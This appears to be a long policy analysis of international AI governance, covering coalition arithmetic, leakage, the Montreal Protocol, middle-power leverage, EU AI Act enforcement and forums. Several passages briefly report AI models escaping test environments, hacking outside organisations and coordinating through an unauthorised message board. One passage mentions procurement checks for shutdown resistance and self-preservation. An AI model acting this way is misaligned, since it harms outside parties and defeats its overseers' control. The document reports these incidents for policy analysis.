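| Benefit to each member from one state's compliance (b) | 0.4 | 1.5 |
| c/b | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| Minimum coalition | 3 states | 7 states |
| Net gain per member at that size | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Net result with one state fewer | −0.2 | −1.0 |
| Gain to an outsider who benefits without paying | 1.2 | 10.5 |

Snidal used this kind of reasoning against hegemonic stability theory. Even if no single state gains enough to provide a public good alone, a few states together might, and the result can be better for everyone than dependence on a hegemon. In *Hegemonic Decline and the Possibility of International Cooperation*, Hovi and Rasch (1986) agreed with his conclusion but thought his argument was flawed, so they defended the conclusion with another model. The calculation shows that a group could gain by cooperating, but not that it will cooperate.

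The last row of the table shows the main reason it might not. In the reporting case, a coalition of exactly three holds together if its members know that the rule will collapse when one leaves. A fourth member weakens that threat, because each of the four gains 0.6, but one that leaves while the other three carry on gets 1.2. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* calls a coalition internally stable when no member has an incentive to leave. The four-member coalition is not stable in this sense, even though it is better for its members than a coalition of three.

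An easy solution for reporting is to share reports only with members. A state that leaves the group of four then gives up 0.6 and gets nothing. Economists use the term "club good" for something that many can use at once but that a provider can withhold from others. The members of a reporting network could send urgent warnings to everyone and keep the detailed analysis for themselves. A limit on training can't work this way, because nobody can exclude a country from the benefit of a dangerous model not existing.

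Regional blocs can also form one after another. In the testing case, suppose seven of 20 identical states adopt the rule. Seven of the remaining 13 could then gain by forming a second bloc, even without an agreement with the first. The last six could not, because acting together would bring each of them a benefit of 9 at a cost of 10. Schelling warned that a first coalition can be so large that too few states are left to form another. An African bloc and an Asian one might therefore each benefit their own members, while the last few countries would need some other reason to join.

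Real states differ, and Barrett argues that their differences can make cooperation easier, because a country that gains a lot may pay others to take part. The calculation is most useful for checking whether a proposal needs about three states or thirty.

### Counting compute instead of countries

Schelling contrasted two problems facing whalers. Building a lighthouse requires only enough contributors to spread the cost, however many other ships use the light. When whalers want to preserve the whales, the number of ships outside the agreement matters more, because if enough outsiders hunt without limit, restraint isn't worthwhile no matter how many others practice it.

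His example of a crowded harbour shows how quickly outsiders can raise the number of participants required. The harbour clogs when more than 40 ships use it at once. If 90 of 100 owners agree to operate only a third of the time, 30 of their ships and the 10 others use the harbour at once, which is exactly the limit. With 120 owners, all of them would have to agree.

Shared incident reporting resembles the lighthouse. A training limit resembles the whaling agreement, so an official assessing one should replace the number of members with their combined share of frontier compute, S. If complete coverage would be worth V to each member, and the benefit rises in proportion to coverage, a state gains by joining when S × V > c, or S > c/V.

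Suppose, for illustration, that V is 10 and c is 3. The members then need more than 30% of the relevant compute. The estimates by location given earlier put 72% in the United States and about 10% in China, which leaves about 18% in all other countries combined.

| Who accepts the training limit | Share of AI compute covered | Net result per member (invented values) |
|---|---|---|
| Every country except the United States and China | 18% | −1.2 |
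| Every country except the United States | 28% | −0.2 |
| Every country except China | 90% | 6.0 |
| Every country | 100% | 7.0 |

A coalition of more than 190 countries would thus fail where the United States and a few partners might succeed. Even the 18% is generous, because it includes chips that run finished models, while American and Chinese companies account for nearly all the computation used to train frontier models. A country with no frontier developer gives up almost nothing by accepting a ceiling, because it has no training runs to stop. Many such signatures might help establish a norm, but they would restrain very little training.

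The third row also deserves some caution because it assumes that 90% coverage provides 90% of the benefit. If a single unrestrained run could cause the harm, leaving out China, where the near-frontier developer Moonshot is based, could remove most of that benefit.

Incident reporting needs a different weighting of states, because incidents happen wherever people use AI. A Kenyan bank or a Korean hospital can report a failure in an American or Chinese model without asking the developer's government. A reporting network without the United States and China would miss accidents inside their laboratories, but it could cover many of the failures its members experience.

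### Leakage

Leakage is the movement of a restricted activity to places the rule does not cover. In Barrett's account of pollution, a country that cuts its emissions raises its industry's costs, so some production moves abroad and emissions there increase. The countries that act first pay for the cut and also lose business. Blomquist and colleagues call the same movement by AI developers "regulatory flight."

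To include leakage in the calculation, let ℓ be the fraction of each member's contribution that outsiders cancel out. The benefit from one member's compliance falls from b to b(1 − ℓ), and the minimum coalition becomes the first whole number above

c / [b(1 − ℓ)].

In the invented testing case, leakage of 30% raises the minimum from seven states to ten, and leakage of 50% raises it to 14. If everything leaks, no coalition is large enough. The rate would probably fall as more countries joined, because developers would have fewer places to go, so the first members would face the highest leakage.

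AI work can leak to countries without the rule even if a company keeps its headquarters and chips where they are. A developer can rent computing power abroad over the internet, and people at home can download a model trained elsewhere. Leakage is a smaller problem for incident reporting, since a hospital is unlikely to move abroad to avoid reporting, but a company might still withdraw a product from a country whose reporting duties it dislikes.

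A treaty's success can make leakage worse. Barrett describes an Atlantic tuna treaty under which members limit their catch to protect the stock. As the stock recovers, outsiders can earn more by fishing, and owners can escape the limits by registering their boats in a non-member country. Similarly, a ceiling on training could increase the reward for ignoring it if it slowed most developers.

### How the Montreal Protocol dealt with outsiders

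The Montreal Protocol, a treaty to phase out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, had to deal with free-riding and leakage. A country outside it would still benefit from a healthier ozone layer and could take over the manufacturing that members gave up. According to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*, 24 countries negotiated the protocol in 1987 and every UN member later ratified it.

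The Montreal Protocol's first safeguard was a minimum-participation clause, which delays a treaty's obligations until enough states have joined. *Article 16*, as published on the UN Environment Programme's website, required at least 11 ratifications from countries or regional organisations that accounted for two-thirds of the estimated world consumption of the ozone-depleting chemicals the treaty controlled, based on 1986 levels. A government could therefore ratify without fear of bearing the cost alone, and 11 small consumers could not bring the treaty into force.

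The two-thirds rule would work badly if copied directly into a compute treaty. The treaty could never take effect without the United States, because all other countries together have only about 28% of AI compute. It could take effect without China if the United States and any ten other countries joined. If a limit needs both the United States and China, negotiators should name them in the clause rather than set a threshold just above 90%, because estimates of compute are too rough to support one.

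An entry-into-force clause can also be too lenient. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change entered into force without the United States after Russia ratified it. Barrett concluded that, without American participation, the protocol would not materially reduce greenhouse gases in the atmosphere.

The Montreal Protocol's second safeguard was trade restrictions. Under the amended text in UNEP's *Article 4*, members had to ban imports of the first group of chemicals from non-members starting in 1990, and exports to them starting in 1993. Later provisions covered products containing the chemicals, and members agreed to discourage exports of the technology for making the chemicals. Members could exempt a non-member that complied with the controls and supplied its data, so a country could avoid the bans without joining the treaty.

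Barrett argues that leakage made the threat of trade restrictions credible. Members would lose production to outsiders if they kept trading with them, so they had a reason to carry out the threat. Each new member also made staying out more expensive, because an outsider lost another trading partner.

In the invented testing case, a state that stays out saves the cost of 10 but loses the 1.5 that its own compliance would have brought it, so it gains 8.5. Members could change this by refusing to trade with non-members. If trade with each partner is worth 1 and 14 of the other 19 states belong, a state can trade with 14 partners by joining or five by staying out. Joining is then worth nine more in trade, which outweighs the 8.5 gained by staying out. Seven states are enough for members to gain from the rule, but with so few members, outsiders would still prefer to stay out. A participation clause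 set at 15 would start the rule only when every member preferred to stay and every outsider preferred to join.

After the protocol was amended in 1990, industrial countries also compensated developing countries for the agreed additional cost of complying, through a fund that had raised $1.6 billion by 2006.

Conditions were more favorable for the Montreal Protocol than they are for AI rules. A 1988 analysis by the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the protocol's cuts would bring the United States benefits worth 65 times their cost even if it acted alone. The United States, Canada and three European countries had already banned the main ozone-depleting chemicals in aerosols in the late 1970s. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that manufacturers had reasonable substitutes and that the public could easily understand a higher risk of skin cancer. Frontier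 AI developers have no ready substitute for a large training run, and the United States, which has most of the compute, opposes binding international rules.

Trade restrictions can fail even when they are credible. Members of the Atlantic tuna treaty imposed them, but the treaty had only about 35 parties, so they had limited influence on countries that could sell at home or to other non-members. American AI companies likewise have a huge domestic market, so a middle-power coalition that closed its markets might lose access to the best models before it changed how anyone trained them.

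### A procedure for any proposed rule

1. Write the rule as a single action by a named actor, such as "a hospital reports a serious AI failure to the health ministry". If the sentence needs two verbs, classify each part separately.
2. Imagine that one country does nothing. If only that country loses, the problem is coordination. If everyone loses a little, it is an aggregate effort. If everyone loses nearly all the benefit, it is a weakest link or mutual restraint. If one other country's work is enough for everyone, it is a single best effort.
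3. Estimate c and b for a typical member and find the first whole number above c/b. Repeat with b halved, since the first guess will probably be optimistic.
4. List who controls the activity and add up the willing states' shares of it. For a training limit, count frontier compute. For incident reports, count the places where people use the systems. If one absent state could defeat the rule's purpose, treat it as essential whatever the total.
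5. Ask where a company would go to avoid the rule, reduce b by the amount likely to leak, and calculate the minimum again.
6. Decide what members can withhold from outsiders at an acceptable cost to themselves. Set the participation clause at the point where members would rather stay than leave, and name any essential state in it.
7. If the willing states fall short, look for a version of the rule that they can check at their own borders, as the tanker negotiators did, and go back to the first step.

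## What states other than the United States and China can bargain with

A coalition has more influence over outsiders if its members have something to offer or withhold. American and Chinese developers sell their models abroad and rely on foreign equipment and materials for their chips, so other governments can bargain with access to those markets and supplies. How much this helps a government depends on what it would lose by offering or withholding access and on how Washington, Beijing or the companies could respond.

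### Weaponized interdependence

In 2019 the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman called the use of economic networks for coercion "weaponized interdependence". They argued that states rarely depend on one another equally, because banks, internet companies and manufacturers tend to connect through a few hubs. A state with legal authority over a hub can collect information about everyone who uses it (the "panopticon effect") and shut others out (the "chokepoint effect"). One of their examples was SWIFT, the messaging system banks use for international payments, which cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

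To use a hub on its territory as leverage, a state also needs laws and agencies that can compel the companies there to act. The United States has both, and some of its rules apply abroad. Brookings notes that American "foreign direct product rules" cover some chip-making equipment that companies build in other countries with American technology. A company based in Europe may therefore have to follow American rules as well as those of its own government.

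Europe experienced the chokepoint effect in June 2026. According to Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey's *Access is Not Safety*, Anthropic gave the EU's cybersecurity agency, NATO and other European organisations access to Claude Mythos 5 on June 2. The model can find flaws in critical software, which helps defenders as well as attackers. Ten days later the US Commerce Department issued the order against foreign users that led Anthropic to suspend Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Washington lifted the order on July 1. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey write that the official reason for it had proved overstated.

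European defenders lost access to the model for about 19 days, although no European government had broken an agreement or had any say in when access would return. The order also cut Americans off from both models. Using a chokepoint usually hurts its owner too, and middle powers would face the same problem if they used theirs.

| Asset | Main holders outside the two great powers | Cost of using it | Likely response |
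|---|---|---|---|
| Market access | The EU, and other large markets such as India, Japan and Brazil | Local users may lose the best models | Trade retaliation, or a switch to downloadable models |
| Conditions of purchase | Any government or large regulated buyer | Fewer bidders and higher prices | A special version for that buyer |
| Lithography and memory chips | The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea | Lost exports and harm to allies' factories | US licensing rules, tariffs, security pressure |
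| Data-centre sites and energy | Countries with spare electricity, such as Sweden | Lost investment | Building elsewhere, or withholding chips |
| Capital | The EU, Japan, the Gulf states | Less money for domestic needs | Turning to American investors |
| Critical minerals | Mining countries | Lost export revenue | Stockpiles, new mines, substitutes |

### The EU's power over its market

The EU has the clearest legal means of setting conditions on market access. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Unless they successfully contest this presumption, providers must assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, including cyberattacks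 and loss of human control (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026).

The AI Office can request information, ask for access to a model to evaluate it and require a provider to reduce a risk. It can also fine the provider or tell it to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026). For a company with a turnover of €40 billion, that would be €1.2 billion. A developer that spends tens of billions on computing might treat such a fine as a business expense, but losing the European market would be harder to accept.

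Withdrawal would also hurt Europe, because it would affect European users in roughly the same way as the American order did in June. The harm would be smaller if a competitor sold a similar model that met the rules. The Commission therefore has more leverage over one careless developer than over the whole industry. It has the least leverage over open-weight models, which nobody can recall.

The AI Office is small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The Office can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts, and people who work with AI providers can report violations through a secure channel.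 Such reports could be more valuable than extra inspectors if a company has not disclosed the problem.

So far the Commission has preferred technical dialogue with providers, which it calls its "first tool of choice", and reserves formal powers for cases where dialogue fails. Most relevant providers have signed the code of practice for general-purpose AI, but Schwab and colleagues point out that the code binds only its signatories and that following it does not create a legal presumption of compliance.

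France's president, Emmanuel Macron, has reportedly proposed tying market access to safety principles. After talks in Paris with about 50 participants, he set out three priorities, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*: independent public assessments of advanced models, faster sharing of serious-incident alerts and accountability for developers. A market-access condition would give companies a commercial reason to respect such principles, but someone would have to decide when a company had broken them, which is much harder than getting the company to endorse them.

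### What twenty jurisdictions have put into law

Few other markets could make a similar demand under their current laws. Schwab and colleagues searched official gazettes, statute databases and regulators' publications in twenty jurisdictions between June 8 and July 30, 2026. They recorded provisions on systemic risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and their monitoring, and serious incident reporting. When a completed search found nothing on a subject, they recorded an absence. They then checked their findings with outside experts, in interviews for Canada, Chile and Japan and in writing for the other jurisdictions.

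The study found 382 relevant provisions in 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills, and confirmed 205 absences. Only 85 of the provisions were binding, including 26 in the EU, 18 in Brazil, 12 in the United Kingdom and eight in South Korea. Half the jurisdictions had no binding provisions of their own.

A high count can be misleading because Schwab and colleagues generally recorded one provision per section of a document, so a long law can outscore a short, strict one. All 12 of the United Kingdom's binding provisions come from two laws on online safety and crime, and none places a duty on the provider of a general-purpose model. The study also excludes defence and national security, covers only what the texts require and not what happens in practice, and draws some of its categories from EU law, which helps the EU's score.

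South Korea comes closest to the EU. In their summary, Schwab and colleagues list only the EU as having a binding duty on model developers to carry out evaluations, but in their detailed findings they also count Article 30 of South Korea's AI law. The two laws cover different models. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ operations, and a model must also meet tests for technical sophistication and severity of impact. A developer that used 5 × 10²⁵ operations to train a model would face the EU's strictest duties but fall outside the Korean category. To bargain together, the EU and South Korea would first have to agree on which models to cover.

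### Conditions of purchase

Governments can set conditions on the AI they buy without passing a new law. Schwab and colleagues describe a 2026 Japanese procurement guideline that requires checks on generative AI before release and again after a major model update. The guideline binds only companies that sell to the government. The Australian state of New South Wales requires its agencies to assess whether a system can be shut down without resisting and whether it shows signs of deception or self-preservation.

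Financial supervisors can apply similar pressure through the companies they license. The central bank of the United Arab Emirates expects banks to have outside experts review their AI suppliers' cybersecurity every year. The guidance is not formally binding, but a bank that ignores it risks losing its licence. An AI company might ignore the central bank, but it will probably take the review seriously if every bank in the country asks for it.

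Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, has reportedly demanded that buyers be able to cut off a model. A small country might secure this right in a contract even if it could never influence how a developer trains its models. The contract would need to specify who can give the order, how quickly the supplier must comply, and how the hospital or payment system using the model will work afterwards. Such a clause would protect a buyer from a misbehaving model, but it would not have helped in June, when users needed to keep a model running.

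A supplier may meet a single buyer's conditions only in a special version for that buyer. Brookings proposes that middle powers buy from one another's suppliers under binding, reciprocal commitments, starting with critical systems such as hospitals, electricity grids and railways. In these sectors, a buyer may care more about who controls a system than about its price. New suppliers would gain reliable revenue and operating data, while taxpayers would probably pay more than for the cheapest American or Chinese product. Such purchases could give middle powers an alternative to American and Chinese systems, but they would not directly make an American laboratory test its next model more carefully.

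### Lithography, memory and minerals

Middle powers are home to some of the most important suppliers in chip production. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the most advanced chips. South Korean companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that AI processors need. According to Brookings, Europe, Japan and South Korea also supply the American chip industry with optics, measuring equipment, wafers and other materials.

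A memory embargo would work faster than a lithography embargo. New AI processors need new memory, so a Korean export ban could reduce the supply of processors within months. Lithography machines already in factories would keep working as long as they had parts and servicing, so a ban on new machines would mostly limit future production. A lithography ban would also harm potential partners first, because ASML's main customers include TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea.

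Brookings expects that even a carefully presented middle-power project could lead Washington to threaten new licence conditions on AI processors, stricter terms in cloud contracts or pressure through security relationships. Washington could also use Section 232, an American trade law that allows tariffs on national-security grounds. South Korea would find the security pressure especially hard to ignore because it relies on American troops.

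Countries in Africa, Latin America and elsewhere mine materials that the electronics industry needs, but this gives them limited leverage because China refines most of the world's supply of several of these materials. A mining country that stopped exporting might therefore hurt Chinese refiners before it affected an American AI company. Customers could also draw on stockpiles while they looked for other suppliers.

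### Data-centre sites, energy and capital

Sweden has plenty of low-carbon electricity, and other countries can offer land or a quick connection to the grid. Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, suggests that middle powers build secure data centres with frontier developers in return for guaranteed access to their models. Developers might welcome this because it would improve their bargaining position with the American government.

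Local data centres probably would not have protected Europe in June. The American order depended on who the users were, so Swedes might not have been allowed to use the models even if they ran in Sweden. Host countries also need American hardware. Brookings reports that Noetra, a Japanese initiative developing models for robotics, plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, which leaves it exposed to decisions in Washington. A host government could still shut down a data centre on its territory, but that would deter future investors.

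Forethought also recommends widespread adoption of frontier AI, because developers would lose more revenue by cutting off a large customer. But a country that runs its tax office and hospitals on a foreign model would also lose more if access ended, so adoption adds bargaining power only if the country keeps a workable alternative.

Money could buy middle powers some influence, but they do not have enough to dominate the market. Forethought suggests that governments invest heavily in AI companies when they go public and ask for guaranteed access in return. But a shareholder's contract cannot override an export-control order, and American developers have other sources of capital.

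Governments could instead spend the money on their own industries. Brookings estimates that a credible middle-power programme for industrial AI would need several hundred billion dollars over several years, but the most plausible European and national instruments could provide tens of billions. It suggests a common European bond, but EU members would have to agree unanimously to the necessary budget changes, and the bloc is due to start repaying its pandemic-era borrowing in 2028.

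### The dispute over frontier development

The AI safety organisations Conjecture and ControlAI have the most ambitious plan, which is for middle powers to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They argue that automating AI research could give a country a lead that nobody else could close. Middle powers cannot win that race, so without an agreement they might have to ally with a superpower and hope that it respected their sovereignty afterwards.

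Under the plan, members would restrict exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, the members would jointly tighten export controls, then impose sanctions and embargoes, and eventually isolate it completely from their economies. In extreme cases they could claim a right to pre-emptive self-defence. Acting together is meant to stop the outsider from punishing members one at a time.

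The agreement would take effect once its members accounted for at least 20% of the world's economic output and 20% of its population. By rough current estimates, the EU and India could meet both conditions alone. Economic output and population are suitable measures for a coalition that intends to pressure others, but poor measures of how much AI development its members could stop at home. They could stop little, because they have a small share of the world's compute.

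The plan's weakness is that members would have to make large sacrifices before they knew whether it would work. The United States could offer any one of them chips and models in exchange for leaving. Conjecture and ControlAI concede that even complete isolation might fail once a superpower believed superintelligence was close, because it might accept enormous temporary losses for a permanent advantage. By then, the coalition could only threaten military action against a nuclear-armed state.

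Forethought proposes using some of the same assets to secure access to frontier AI. Middle powers would keep supplying the United States with chips and diplomatic support, and the United States would keep giving them access on equal terms. If it refused, they would threaten to sell chips and chip-making equipment to China instead. Forethought acknowledges that this is far outside mainstream politics. The threat is also flawed as a way to make AI safer, because carrying it out would shift computing power to China without restraining either country.

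Forethought also worries that the United States might break the bargain once it had superintelligence. It therefore proposes "kill switches", which would let allies destroy American data centres if they lost access. It also proposes that developers build superintelligence to refuse any order to crush other countries. Forethought admits that this would be very hard to verify, and that making it truly binding would require the United States to give up military and political power to AI permanently. Few governments would accept that, even if they trusted the system.

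Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that access alone leaves decisions about training and oversight to others. They propose that mid-sized economies pool their chips, energy, researchers and data to build frontier models together. Members could use the resulting models without US permission and would have a say in how developers trained and controlled them. Distributed training now allows data centres in several countries to work on one model, so no single site would have to power the whole training run.

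But pooling does not create more chips. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey estimate that Europe has about a tenth as much working AI compute as the United States, and they expect a large gap to remain through 2030. Nobody has yet demonstrated the most promising distributed techniques at the scale of the largest frontier models. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey also accept that a partnership would not automatically favour safety. It might become another competitor, especially if its members judged it by how quickly it caught up.

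Forethought advises middle powers against building their own frontier models because catching up with the United States would be too hard. Brookings supports some shared training runs and research but would concentrate on industrial uses, where middle powers already have factories, customers and data. European efforts are at an early stage. On December 2, 2026, the Élysée, France's presidency, announced EFAI, a public-private initiative for European AI research, alongside its *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (2026). Euronews' *Eight European groups agree in Paris to collaborate* (2026) reported a separate industry agreement the next day.

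Brookings rejects using supply positions in lithography, memory and similar goods to apply pressure. It argues that threats would provoke the confrontation middle powers should try to avoid, and that mutual dependence already gives both sides a reason for restraint. It recommends stockpiles, several suppliers and software that customers can move between cloud providers. This is sensible advice for a country that wants to survive another cutoff, but it offers less to one that wants to change how a laboratory trains its models, because the laboratory would lose nothing by ignoring that country.

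### Leicht's case and the evidence since

Leicht makes the broadest objection in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, an essay online by February 2026. He argues that trying to influence frontier development from outside does not work and also damages the cause of AI safety. A foreign rule may survive while companies can comply easily, but once it becomes a burden, developers can enlist the American government against it. He adds that technology rules spread most easily when mid-level officials negotiate them with little political attention, and that AI now attracts far too much attention for that.

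Leicht thinks the damage occurs on both sides of the Atlantic. Americans come to associate safety with European control and become more hostile to it, while governments elsewhere see safety advocates as people who would spend scarce national influence on a global mission. He would rather have those advocates help middle powers defend themselves against misuse, prepare for economic disruption and put AI to good use. He allows that these countries could influence AI development later, from a stronger position.

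Leicht's point about delays has held up poorly for the rules on frontier models. The EU's proposal to postpone parts of the AI Act concerned high-risk uses and, according to Lawfare, did not directly affect the Commission's powers over general-purpose models. Those powers took effect on schedule in August. Leicht had conceded that the Act's general weaknesses applied least to this part of the law.

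His doubts about enforcement have not yet been fully tested. In July OpenAI disclosed that models had escaped a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then found three cases in which its models had broken into outside organisations. On September 11 a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict, withdraw or recall models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, observed that the Commission had not previously publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents. Political attention seems to have made the Commission bolder, contrary to what Leicht's argument would suggest.

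By October the EU was investigating both companies, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). It was unclear whether the Act covered models that escaped during testing, and *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disputed its reach. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies in early December and that formal proceedings could begin that month. The companies evidently take the law seriously enough to answer questions, but the Commission has not shown that it can make them do anything expensive.

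Other events support Leicht's argument. The June cutoff showed how quickly Washington could take away something its allies needed, and Trump's November statement opposing "globalist" regulation fits Leicht's prediction about American sovereignty. Neither proves that safety campaigns abroad caused the hostility, since the administration had other reasons to resist foreign control of a strategic industry. American companies were also willing to sign Macron's Paris Call, though a French safety group complained that it was too weak (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*).

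Schwab and colleagues observe that most middle powers have already made the change Leicht recommends, since their rules mostly concern how AI is used. Countries outside the EU have therefore hardly tried the approach he considers a failure, so the pending European cases will be better evidence. His central claim will look much weaker if the Commission requires stronger containment during tests and the companies adopt it in their American laboratories. If the companies instead appeal to the US government and the Commission settles for more paperwork, he will have been largely right.

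## Choosing a forum and drafting a common text

A coalition with leverage still needs a common text and a forum to negotiate it in, and it has many forums to choose from. AI came up in 128 of 194 statements at the UN General Assembly's annual debate in September 2026, up from five delegations four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). A UN News report in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) put the number of leaders who raised concerns about AI that week at 135. Many of their governments also belong to regional organisations and attend AI summits. They need to choose a forum with care because it largely determines who can block a rule, and to draft the text with care because its wording determines how much anyone has to change.

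### Regime complexes and forum shopping

A regime complex is a set of overlapping institutions that govern one issue with no hierarchy among them. Raustiala and Victor (2004) introduced the term in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, a study of who controls the genetic material in seeds and plants. Trade officials treated this as a question of patents, environment officials as one of national sovereignty, and agriculture officials as one of sharing seeds. Each group had its own treaties, and none could overrule the others. In such a complex, existing agreements limit what negotiators can write in a new one. Negotiators often use vague wording where two regimes meet and leave whoever applies the rules to resolve the conflict.

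Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, described regime complexes as falling between a single integrated regime and many unconnected ones. They thought a loose complex could suit climate policy better than one comprehensive treaty, because governments wanted different things and could adapt separate agreements as they learned. They also warned that a badly managed complex could become chaotic or gridlocked.

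Forum shopping means taking an issue to whichever body is most likely to give the desired answer. The United States can discuss AI principles in the G7, where China has no seat, and China can use the organisation it founded in July. Norway and Finland also forum-shopped in September, when they collected leaders' signatures instead of negotiating a resolution with all 193 UN members.

Small states are usually at a disadvantage when choosing a forum. *The Empire's New Clothes* (Benvenisti and Downs, 2007) argued that fragmentation across forums helps powerful states, which can move to another forum when they start losing in one. Weaker states find it harder to trade concessions across issues when each issue has its own meeting. They also have fewer people to send. A ministry with three AI specialists can't follow six sets of negotiations, so it may end up accepting texts that others have written.

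### One central body or many

In spring 2023, three of OpenAI's founders proposed an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency for superintelligence, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres soon supported the idea. Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reported that the search for a single institution had faded within a year.

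A central body would still offer the advantages Keohane saw in a standing forum, such as shared definitions and easier trades between issues. A small country would also need only one delegation, and great powers would find it harder to escape an unwelcome decision by moving to another forum. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Türkiye's president, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, called in September 2026 for a UN convention on AI.

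Carnegie expects many institutions instead and gives three reasons why this could work. AI governance covers several unrelated jobs, such as summarising the science and regulating military uses, which call for different expertise. Separate bodies can also have different members, so a smaller group can act when the whole UN cannot. Governments can also start with voluntary texts while a treaty is not feasible. Carnegie accepts that the result may include gaps and duplicated work, and it cites cyberspace as a warning of how far discord between great powers can fragment governance.

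In *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) thought a well-designed central regime for a coherent set of issues could help, but that locking in an inadequate one might be worse than fragmentation. Roberts and colleagues (2024) preferred to strengthen existing institutions because they thought a new central body was politically unrealistic.

The case for many bodies is stronger for frontier AI rules, because incident warnings and training limits need different participants. Putting both in one negotiation would let disagreement over training limits delay the warnings. The bodies should still share definitions. If the EU, the African Union and the OECD each define a "serious incident" differently, a company will have to file three reports, and nobody will be able to combine them into a single count.

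### The main forums

| Forum | Members | United States and China | Legal force | Function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | 40 experts serving as individuals | Experts from both, though Washington voted against their appointment | None | Assess the evidence |
| UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance | Open to all 193 UN members | China backs a UN role; the United States rejects global governance of AI | None | Discuss policy and publish a summary |
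| OECD AI Principles | OECD members and other countries that choose to adhere | United States in, China out | Non-binding | Common principles and definitions |
| G7 Hiroshima process | The G7, with a wider group of supporting countries | United States in, China out | Voluntary | Code of conduct for developers of advanced AI |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI | Council of Europe members and other states that join | United States signed in 2024 but has not ratified; China out | Binding on states that ratify | Protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law |
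| AI summit series | Varies with the host | Both endorsed the 2026 declaration | Non-binding | Political declarations and new initiatives |

The Scientific Panel is useful because nobody has to negotiate its findings. As the General Assembly opened in September, the Panel published an account of the July escape of OpenAI's agents, which had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. A Kenyan or Peruvian official could cite that account in a negotiation without relying on OpenAI's version or an American agency's. However, the Panel cannot tell governments how to respond to the escape.

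The Council of Europe convention shows why legal force is a poor measure of a rule's strength. Ramlal (2026, *CAITF Report*) compares regional organisations and classes only the EU's AI Act and this convention as binding. The African Union has a strategy, the Association of Southeast Asian Nations has voluntary guidance, and the Caribbean Community has no collective text. Yet a country could ratify the convention without requiring any developer to test a frontier model before release. The convention lets each government decide how to apply its principles to private companies and exempts activities that protect national security.

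The summit series has had a different problem, which is that each host can change the subject. At the first summit, in Britain in 2023, 28 nations commissioned a report on the state of the science. In Seoul the next year, 27 nations and the EU agreed to work out thresholds for severe risk, although Computer Weekly's *27 nations and EU to set red lines on AI risk* noted that their statement wasn't specific. The United States and Britain declined to sign the Paris summit's declaration in 2025. India shifted the emphasis to development and access in 2026 and brought the United States back. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva on June 21–22, 2027, under the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust".

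The Security Council is the one UN body that can bind every member state. On September 23, 2026, it held its first meeting specifically about the safety risks of increasingly capable AI systems. France, which held the presidency, argued that AI makes dangerous biological, chemical and cyber expertise easier to obtain, which would bring it within the Council's mandate. But the United States and China can each veto a resolution, and Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the meeting that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Middle powers can use the Council to draw attention to a danger, but it is unlikely to impose a rule on a permanent member.

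### What a consensus rule does

Under a consensus rule, a text passes only if no government objects. In 2013, governments decided to discuss autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action, under a Geneva treaty on conventional weapons. The treaty's members, including the United States, China and Russia, decide by consensus. In 2021, many members wanted to start negotiating a binding agreement, but others objected, so the conference only extended the discussions.

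*U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (The Science Diplomat, 2026) reports that governments agreed to start developing rules on autonomous weapons in November 2026. Experts now have two years to draft a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia had also resisted binding rules. A government that prefers no rule can benefit from staying in such a forum, because each extra year of discussion is another year without one.

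Deciding by vote prevents a single state from blocking a text, but the text may not be binding. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to three for further consultations on autonomous weapons. The Assembly's resolutions do not bind members, so the three opponents could ignore the result.

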